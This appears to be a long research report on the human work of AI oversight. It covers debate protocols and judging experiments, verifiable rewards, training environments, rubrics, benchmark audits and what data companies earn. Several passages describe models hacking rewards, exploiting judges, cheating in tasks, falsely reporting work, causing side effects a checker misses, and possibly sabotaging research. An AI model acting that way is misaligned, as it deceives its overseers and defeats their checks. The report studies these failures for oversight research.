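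People disagree, so the researchers also designed a version for noisy judgments. Suppose a model is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study for having a clear flaw. It has to estimate what share of people would see the flaw, say 75%. If its opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

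In this version, the number of judgments grows in proportion to K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to people's opinions. If K is 3, shifting every human judgment by one percentage point changes the chance of a given final answer by at most three points. A longer task doesn't need more judgments as long as K stays the same.

The theorem shows that longer tasks need not require more human judgments, but the constant number required can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol would use about 20 million judgments to settle one disputed step. That figure comes from the constants in a proof, and a developer would accept a much rougher check. But even an estimate of the share of people who agree, accurate to within five percentage points, takes about 400 raters.

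The method also requires the model to write out a complete argument that people could check by reading all of it. In the software example, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debates that focus on one part of an argument avoid this documentation, but they are vulnerable to the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest model can split an easy question into hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

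For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that it is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest model claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest model can use the test to show that one of these claims is false, but it has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate continues on a true claim.

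The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes the honest model's task. In prover–estimator debate, one model, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and people judge only the last claim.

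In the example with primes, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover can't locate the factors either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten smaller ones, the error falls to about one point. The prover gains very little from obfuscation because its reward depends on the size of the error.

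The disadvantage is that some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover is only guaranteed to win if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug is fairly stable, because it still holds even if a sixth of all studies turn out to be flawed. A long proof that fails if any step fails is much less stable.

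Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure instability with a number ρ, which is 4 in the drug example. With d levels of splitting, they guarantee an honest prover an average payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

With ρ = 4 and four levels, this is about 0.001, on a scale where the maximum is around 1. Learning from such a weak signal could take a great many debates, each of which ends with a human judgment. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level, so each split has to be small.

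A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The guarantee now looks sound, but it does not cover every argument that debaters might make.

### Why debate needs research on judges

Debate fails if people can't judge the final claim, however well the models play. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested taking majority votes, choosing people who judge well, and giving judges better instructions and training.

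In the 2019 essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that researchers should study these questions in experiments with people. Models could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so people could play both the debaters and the judge. The experiments would show whether honest debaters tend to win, and would do so before anyone relied on debate to train an advanced system. They would also take a lot of human work, although most of it would be research rather than routine labeling.

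### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

Most of the experiments that followed used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers mainly chose science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw it only briefly or not at all and chose between two answers. This gave the debaters an advantage over the judge, and the researchers could still measure accuracy because they knew the right answer.

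The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for each answer, with short supporting quotes. Crowd workers then had up to 90 seconds with the story. They were most accurate with the quotes but not the arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotes, and 57 with quotes and arguments. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so a worker who was right 65% of the time cost an average of 41 cents per judgment.

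A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counterarguments and gave judges up to five minutes with the story. Under one scoring rule, judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotes alone and 72.2% with quotes, arguments and counterarguments, which was not a significant difference. The second turn brought no benefit but took extra time. In a pilot, judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments and another 56 on the counterarguments.

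In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result after changing several things. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

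In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Software marked which quotes really came from the story. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct with one adviser | Correct without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
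| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate helped most when the debaters were skilled. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated quotes and responded poorly to its opponent. Khan and colleagues improved their debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and picking the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because developers train models to be convincing whether or not they mean to. The debaters could still improve, since in two-thirds of the debates where human judges chose the wrong answer, the debater with the right answer had used poor quotes.

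### How much judging time debate saved

Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as sessions with a single adviser. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. But each round of debate contained more text, so the judge had only about a tenth less to read (about 3,600 characters, compared with about 4,000). Answers were also more accurate with debate. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story in quotes.

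Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, which took over 1,000 hours, or a little more than nine minutes each if both figures cover the same work. Reading a story of this length takes 15 to 30 minutes, and people who do so get at least 89% of the questions right. Debate therefore reached nearly the same accuracy in perhaps a third to two-thirds of the time. This estimate is rough because the nine-minute average also includes judgments made with a single adviser or with no help.

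This saving disappears if people need to answer several questions about the same text. Someone who has read a story can answer a dozen questions about it, but each debate settles only one. The same could apply to the 400-page report if labelers have to compare many summaries of it.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Models could therefore hold thousands of debates in advance, and people could judge them whenever they had time. Judges also knew fairly well when they were right. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate, so a developer could keep those and send the remaining questions to experts. Combining six judges' votes raised accuracy to as much as 98%, but required six times as much judging.

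Good judges took effort to find. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21. Michael and colleagues' best two judges were right in all 36 of their debates, while others ended debates too early or missed clear arguments. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

### What hidden passages can't test

In these experiments, the debaters' only built-in advantage is having the text. Anyone could become an expert by reading it for half an hour, and a short quote can often settle the dispute. An expert in law or biology also has skills that a judge can't acquire from a quote. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes, model judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

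The questions are also unusually well suited to debate. Each has an agreed answer, one of the two debaters is always right, and the judge has no prior opinion about the fictional story. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test political or ethical questions, or judges with strong existing views. They also did not find that obfuscated arguments caused many problems, but a short story may not contain enough material to construct such an argument.

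Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including math, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. That adviser was easy to beat, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Compared with judges who answered the question themselves, debate helped when the judge couldn't read the text the questions were about, and results were mixed on the other tasks.

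People may be better than models at learning from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI judges did not. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the result.

### Human judging in debate training

Training a model through debate would take far more judgments than testing it. Michael and colleagues suggest having people judge debates on many subjects, then training a judge model to predict their decisions. The judge model would decide most training debates, much as a reward model scores most outputs in RLHF. People would still judge some debates as the debaters improved and moved into new subjects, because the debaters might otherwise learn to exploit the judge model.

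Suppose that, in the earlier cost example, debate let a non-expert earning $30 an hour judge in ten minutes what would take an expert four hours. A round of 50,000 judgments would take about 8,300 hours and cost $250,000, compared with 200,000 hours and $20 million for experts. Five rounds would cost $1.25 million. But the experiments with stories replaced only half an hour of reading, so they are weak evidence for a saving of this size.

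Training a model to debate an opponent also seems to teach it to write more useful arguments, even when the judge sees the same number of arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to beat an opponent with models trained to argue as single advisers. In one test, judges read two opposing arguments, with no replies, from each kind of model. They were more accurate with the models trained to debate.

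More recent training experiments have used model judges to supply the rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) explores this for tasks where human labels are expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the judge is weaker than the models it trains and stays fixed during training. Debate led to less reward hacking (exploiting mistakes in the reward) than ordinary AI feedback did, but it did not solve the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

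Model judges have therefore replaced people in some research on debate training, but it is unclear whether this is safe. Khan and colleagues' model judges were less accurate than people, favored longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotes that the software had not verified. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a developer would need human judgments to find out.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The company would train the agent through debate to be honest and continue this training while the agent was in use. If people supplied or checked any of the rewards, they would have to keep doing so during that time.

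## Automatic checking and the human work of building it

A debate judged by people still requires a person to read and decide, but on some tasks a program can decide instead. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that a program computes, for example by running software tests or checking a proof. People work on the tasks and the checks rather than judging individual outputs, so training for longer doesn't require more human judgments, and the program can grade the newest version of the policy as easily as the first.

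### From a bug report to a reward

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 to test models. Developers also train models on tasks built in much the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading and gives examples, including a task from SymPy, a Python mathematics library.

1. The model receives SymPy's code from before its developers fixed a certain bug, along with a user's report of the bug. The report says that a function for solving equations with remainders sometimes misses the solution x = 0. For example, 0⁵ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17, so 0 should be on the list of solutions, but it isn't.
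2. The model reads the code and edits it, without seeing the tests.
3. A program runs two sets of tests on the edited code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the edit hasn't broken anything else.
4. If every test passes, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

In training, the model attempts the same task many times, and the algorithm compares the attempts. In a simple version, each attempt gets the signal

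$$\text{signal} = \text{reward} - \text{average reward}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Successful attempts get +0.75 and become more likely, while failed ones get −0.25. If all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Task builders therefore aim for tasks that are difficult but possible. Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The contractors who reviewed code for CriticGPT took about 50 minutes per review. At that rate, judging 128 attempts by hand would take more than 100 hours, and judging the next version of the model would take another 100.

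Like labels, tasks go out of date, but because they become too easy. Once a model succeeds at a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace that task with a harder one, which someone has to supply.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. At ten seconds per line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

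The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of these programs checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

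People still had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already done this, because the statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library of mathematics. Mistakes in formal statements are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

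Statements can also be too long to check quickly. At the time of the post, a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. As Xena points out, in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did.

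The checking programs take human work too. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, including in the core of Lean, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes creating one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof. The program comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Breitner had not yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

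### What the checks leave out

A proof checker establishes that a theorem is true, but not that anyone can understand why. Software tests leave out more, including whether a solution is well engineered. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some are "nicer", with better engineering trade-offs.

They also don't check what the model tells its user. If a model fixes the SymPy bug and then falsely reports that it tried the fix on three operating systems, the tests still pass and the reward is still 1. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning either.

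Checkers can miss harm as well. Suppose a model has to book a flight in a simulated travel system and deletes someone else's booking along the way. A checker that only looks for the new booking will reward it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for such gaps in the checkers for two sets of simulated computer tasks. A developer can add a check for any particular side effect, but only after someone has thought of it.

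### The price of a simulated workplace

A *training environment* is a simulated workplace or task where a model practices and an automatic grader scores its work. It might be a copy of a shopping website, a spreadsheet program or a company's chat system. Software engineers build the simulation, and people who know the work usually supply the tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to grade them.

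The prices below come from that report, from Barber and Denain, and from 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article about companies that sell training data.

| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan |
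| A record of a complete work process (China) | About 10,000 yuan |

At seven yuan to the dollar, the Chinese records cost about $140 to $1,400 each. Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost roughly four to five times as much as shared rights.

A $2,000 task costs as much as five of the four-hour expert comparisons in the earlier example. Five comparisons are almost useless for training a reward model, but developers can use one task to grade any number of attempts. They can also spread the cost of a website over many tasks and models. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites and reuses them for later models. If a $20,000 site supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the price of each, so most of the money goes on the tasks.

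Some tasks need less new human work because people have already done much of it for other reasons. One project started with 450,000 code changes from public projects on GitHub and turned 21,336 of them into tasks. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and programmers had already written the tests to protect their own software. A program then kept a task only if some of those tests failed before the real fix and passed after it.

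### Quality control and cheating

The hardest part of buying new tasks seems to be managing the people who make them. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts were not that hard to find, but their work was hard to check. Contractors may have a language model do the job for them. If a model never solves a task, a second person may have to attempt it without seeing the answer, to show that it can be solved.

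Models also find ways to cheat, such as looking up a solution online or finding the fix in later versions of the code that the task builder forgot to remove. Interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of a good environment, and one said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task in training. A badly made $200 task can therefore waste far more than its price.

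Models can do some of the building, but the results need checking. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent sets up the software, another handles the tests and a third handles the problem statement. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in websites made by a language model were feasible at first, although up to three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%.

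*Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model write the task, a solution and the tests together, and keeps the task only if the solution passes the tests. This removes impossible or broken tasks. But if the model was wrong about what a user would want, the solution and the tests may share the error, and the task will pass. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that when a model writes a task without specifying the solution, the developer has to get the right outcome afterwards from costly human annotators or a biased AI judge.

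### Rubrics

Many tasks have no test that a program can run. For these, a model can grade outputs against a *rubric*, a list of criteria often written by an expert. Judging is still a matter of opinion, but the expert gives that opinion once per task rather than once per output.

HealthBench, released in 2025, is one example, though it was made to test models rather than train them. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations about health and that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, and a version of GPT-4 grades answers against them.

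Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. In one of their methods, a model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

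One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer recommending all 780 units would fail the three criteria on safe dosing, but a lenient grader could give it 2.7 points, or 51% of the maximum reward. They got their best results by showing a model the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which lets the grader treat a dangerous mistake as decisive.

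Language models wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, mostly from reference answers. During training, the model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them. The same rubric can be used to grade another 16 answers whenever the question comes up again. If a doctor needed an hour to write a rubric and ten minutes to grade an answer, the rubric would save the doctor time from the seventh answer onward.

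In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on part of HealthBench with different rewards and measured how well it did on another part.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| AI judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

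A model given a good answer to work from wrote criteria that were about as useful for training as the human ones. Experts might therefore be able to write one good answer per question and leave the rubric to a model. But the same small model graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that grader scores highly. The experiment also still depended on physicians' criteria for testing.

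Developers had not made this switch by January 2026, when Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics. The Chinese article from 虎嗅网 describes experts splitting some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100. A task can need several criteria because an "email sent" message, for example, doesn't show whether the model wrote to the right person or included the attachment.

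### Mistakes in the tasks

Even heavily reviewed tasks contain many errors. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, and kept 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a new audit of 138 of these, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

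The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required the solution to be written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned. Another 18.8% of the problems, including the SymPy task, had tests for things that weren't in the task description. The SymPy tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one, so a model that fixes the described bug can still get a reward of zero.

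The audit covered problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, even though three experts had approved each one. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable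 tasks at 15–24%.

Both sets are for testing, but training tasks have similar problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections for training coding models, in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

How much this matters for training depends on the kind of error. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.6 more reward than wrong ones on average, instead of 1, so the model learns to answer correctly more slowly. But a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, and a model can learn to write that program. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse.

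Estimates of how much flawed tests harm training vary. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a study in which making half of the checkers too permissive lowered true ability by 7 points. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an experiment on short Python problems in which weak tests made a difference of only 0.20 points. The policy probably has to find a loophole often enough to learn it, which would explain why flawed tests sometimes do little harm.

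Like a reward model, a checker can also become less reliable as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A developer that relies on such a checker has to keep paying people to audit it, especially on difficult problems.

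### Oversight labor or capability labor

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric with 20 criteria for reviewing commercial leases. It is debatable whether the lawyer's fee is part of the cost of aligning AI.

The case for calling it capability labor is that the developer wants to sell a model that can review leases. A competitor with no interest in alignment would need the same rubric and pay the same fee, so the fee puts nobody at a disadvantage. Barber and Denain report that people in the industry also tend to think of RLHF and training environments as separate categories, and different companies often supply them.

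On the other hand, the lawyer's job is much the same as that of the labelers who trained InstructGPT: to specify good outputs so that a model can learn to produce them. Those labelers rewarded correct answers as well as honest ones, and no one excluded the work of rewarding correct answers from the cost of RLHF. Christiano originally worried that getting a person's opinion of each output would be too expensive, and a rubric lets the developer pay for that opinion once. The lawyer's work is still human judgment, even if the developer would have paid for it anyway because it is profitable.

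Classifying each criterion seems more useful than classifying the whole job. One test is to give the model a lease review that it wrote before training and that fails a criterion, and ask it to list the faults without showing it the rubric. If the model can't find the fault, the lawyer is supplying knowledge, which is capability labor. If it does find the fault, the lawyer's work is oversight, because the criterion trains the model to act on knowledge it already had.

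For example, the model may be unable to tell that a local law makes one clause void. But it may be able to tell that another clause is terrible for the client, and leave this out because the client only asked about the rent. If the model can find the fault for 5 of the 20 criteria, and each took equally long to write, a quarter of the lawyer's time was oversight. By the same test, much of the work of stopping models from cheating would also be oversight, since a model that copies a fix from later versions of the code can probably recognize that this wasn't the task.

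The test will miss some oversight, because models don't always mention the flaws they can detect, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries. Its results will also change over time. Once models have learned the local law, they learn nothing new from the criterion about the void clause, and a developer that still needs it is paying for oversight.

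## What AI developers spend on human feedback and expertise

AI developers pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write tasks and rubrics and to compare model outputs, though not all of this work counts as oversight. Developers seldom publish how much they spend, so most public information comes from the data companies that recruit these experts and sell their work. These companies' revenues now total several billion dollars a year. By some estimates, that is more than developers spend on the final training of their models, but it is far less than their total spending on computing.

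### What the data companies take in

The best figures are for Mercor, a three-year-old company that started by finding Indian engineers for American startups. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put the company's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

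Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, so it is a good measure of what customers pay. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, reports that contractors get about two-thirds of it, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. Mercor disclosed in May that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. That comes to at least $364 million over 26 weeks, which is fairly consistent with the $410 million estimate.

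The figures for other companies are less certain. Scale AI gave its revenue to Forbes for *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Surge AI's figure for 2024 comes from a Reuters report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, and a less reliable figure for 2025 comes from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026). The Information got Handshake's revenue from two people familiar with its finances, and Handshake's job advertisement *Software Engineer I, Annotations* gives about the same number.

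Company executives announced the latest figures for Mercor and Snorkel AI, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) and *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Turing also reported its own revenue, according to *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The numbers for two smaller companies are estimates by Sacra, an investment research firm, in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*.

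| Company | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over $2 billion a year | June 2026, annualized | Riley |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Moreau |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | 2024 | OODA Loop |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion a year | 2026, annualized | The Information |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | 2025 | Forbes |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million a year | September 2026, annualized | Deutscher |
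| micro1 | $300 million a year | April 2026, annualized | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Cyprus Mail |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Sacra |

Annualized revenue is a recent month's or week's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a company growing as fast as Mercor, it is much higher than what customers have paid. Doubling Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives $1.2 billion for a full year, compared with the $2 billion annualized figure for June.

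The latest figures for all eight companies add up to about $6.5 billion a year. The total is rough because some of the figures are two years old and the list leaves out smaller companies and developers' own annotators. It also includes money unrelated to training leading models. Scale, for example, builds AI applications for companies such as Ernst & Young and for the US government. The total may also count some work twice. According to 周, Mercor once recruited more than a thousand engineers for leading developers through Scale, and both companies can report revenue from the same labor in such an arrangement.

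A company can also grow quickly by picking up business its competitors lose. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for $14 billion, and Sacra reports that customers including OpenAI and Google then cut ties with Scale. Meta paused its contract with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026. Sacra thinks both events brought business to Handshake, whose annualized revenue from AI training grew from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in a year.

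### Pay and working conditions

Mercor advertised one job for bilingual experts in Chinese law at $70 to $80 an hour. Applicants needed an advanced law degree and at least two years of practice in China, and had to pass two interviews with an AI and a paid trial. Those hired would translate and edit legal material and check its accuracy for at least 20 hours a week over about two months.

Less specialized work pays much less. Some contractors on a Mercor project code-named Musen, about Meta's short videos, earned $21 an hour. When it ended, they received invitations to another project that paid $16 an hour.

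If contractors get two-thirds of what the customer pays, an hour of the legal expert's time costs a developer about $105 to $120, and an hour on the video project cost about $32. The hourly wages of $100 and $30 in the earlier cost example were therefore realistic. Even the most expensive case in that example, $100 million, is less than a fifth of what foundation model companies paid Mercor in six months.

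Most contractors earn far less than the legal experts' rate suggests. Mercor's $14 million a week went to about 30,000 people, or roughly $470 each. Handshake advertises about $60 million a month for more than 30,000 people, or about $460 a week each. Someone working 20 hours a week on the Chinese law project would earn around $1,500. The typical contractor must therefore work far fewer hours, earn a much lower rate, or both.

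Foody (2026) claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but the number working in a given week in May was less than 1% of that.

The work can end without much warning. Mercor's Musen project stopped suddenly in November 2025. Contractors told Forbes that its chat workspace once had more than 5,000 members. A Mercor spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, later said that the recruitment and onboarding materials had described the project as temporary. On some projects, Mercor doesn't officially tell contractors who the customer is.

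Some hourly projects use software that regularly takes screenshots of a contractor's screen to check their hours. Mercor's published policy requires a person to look at the screenshots and the circumstances before deducting any time.

Developers need on-policy labels in bursts, after each new version of a model, so they benefit from hiring thousands of people for a few weeks at a time. Between bursts, developers pay nothing, and the contractors bear the cost of the gaps in work. This makes repeated rounds of labeling cheaper than with permanent staff, at least as long as enough people will accept work on those terms.

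The price also covers more than one person's judgment. On Mercor's system, one contractor writes a task and another approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Snorkel's reviewers grade answers against criteria that can run to several pages. When two reviewers give the same answer different scores, the criteria are usually inconsistent, and Snorkel revises them. These companies therefore charge for some of the work that Stiennon and colleagues did themselves when they trained labelers and answered their questions.

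### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade, according to internal documents described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

The year was probably 2024. PC Gamer gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as an estimated $4 billion, but the company took in about $13 billion that year, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Its 2024 revenue was around $3.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. Training data can include licensed text as well as human judgments, so the $500 million is an upper limit on what OpenAI planned to spend on raters and experts.

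PC Gamer suggests that the expected fall might reflect a move toward training on AI-generated data. Mercor has told potential investors to expect a rise instead, forecasting nearly $69 billion in revenue for 2030, with less than a third from foundation model companies. That share could still exceed $20 billion a year, about 100 times what OpenAI once planned to spend.

Mercor had a reason to be optimistic because it was raising money, and OpenAI made its forecast before most of the recent growth in expert data. Neither forecast is a reliable guide to 2030, but sales have risen so far. OpenAI has since raised its spending forecasts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that it expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. That total doesn't show whether its plans for human data have changed.

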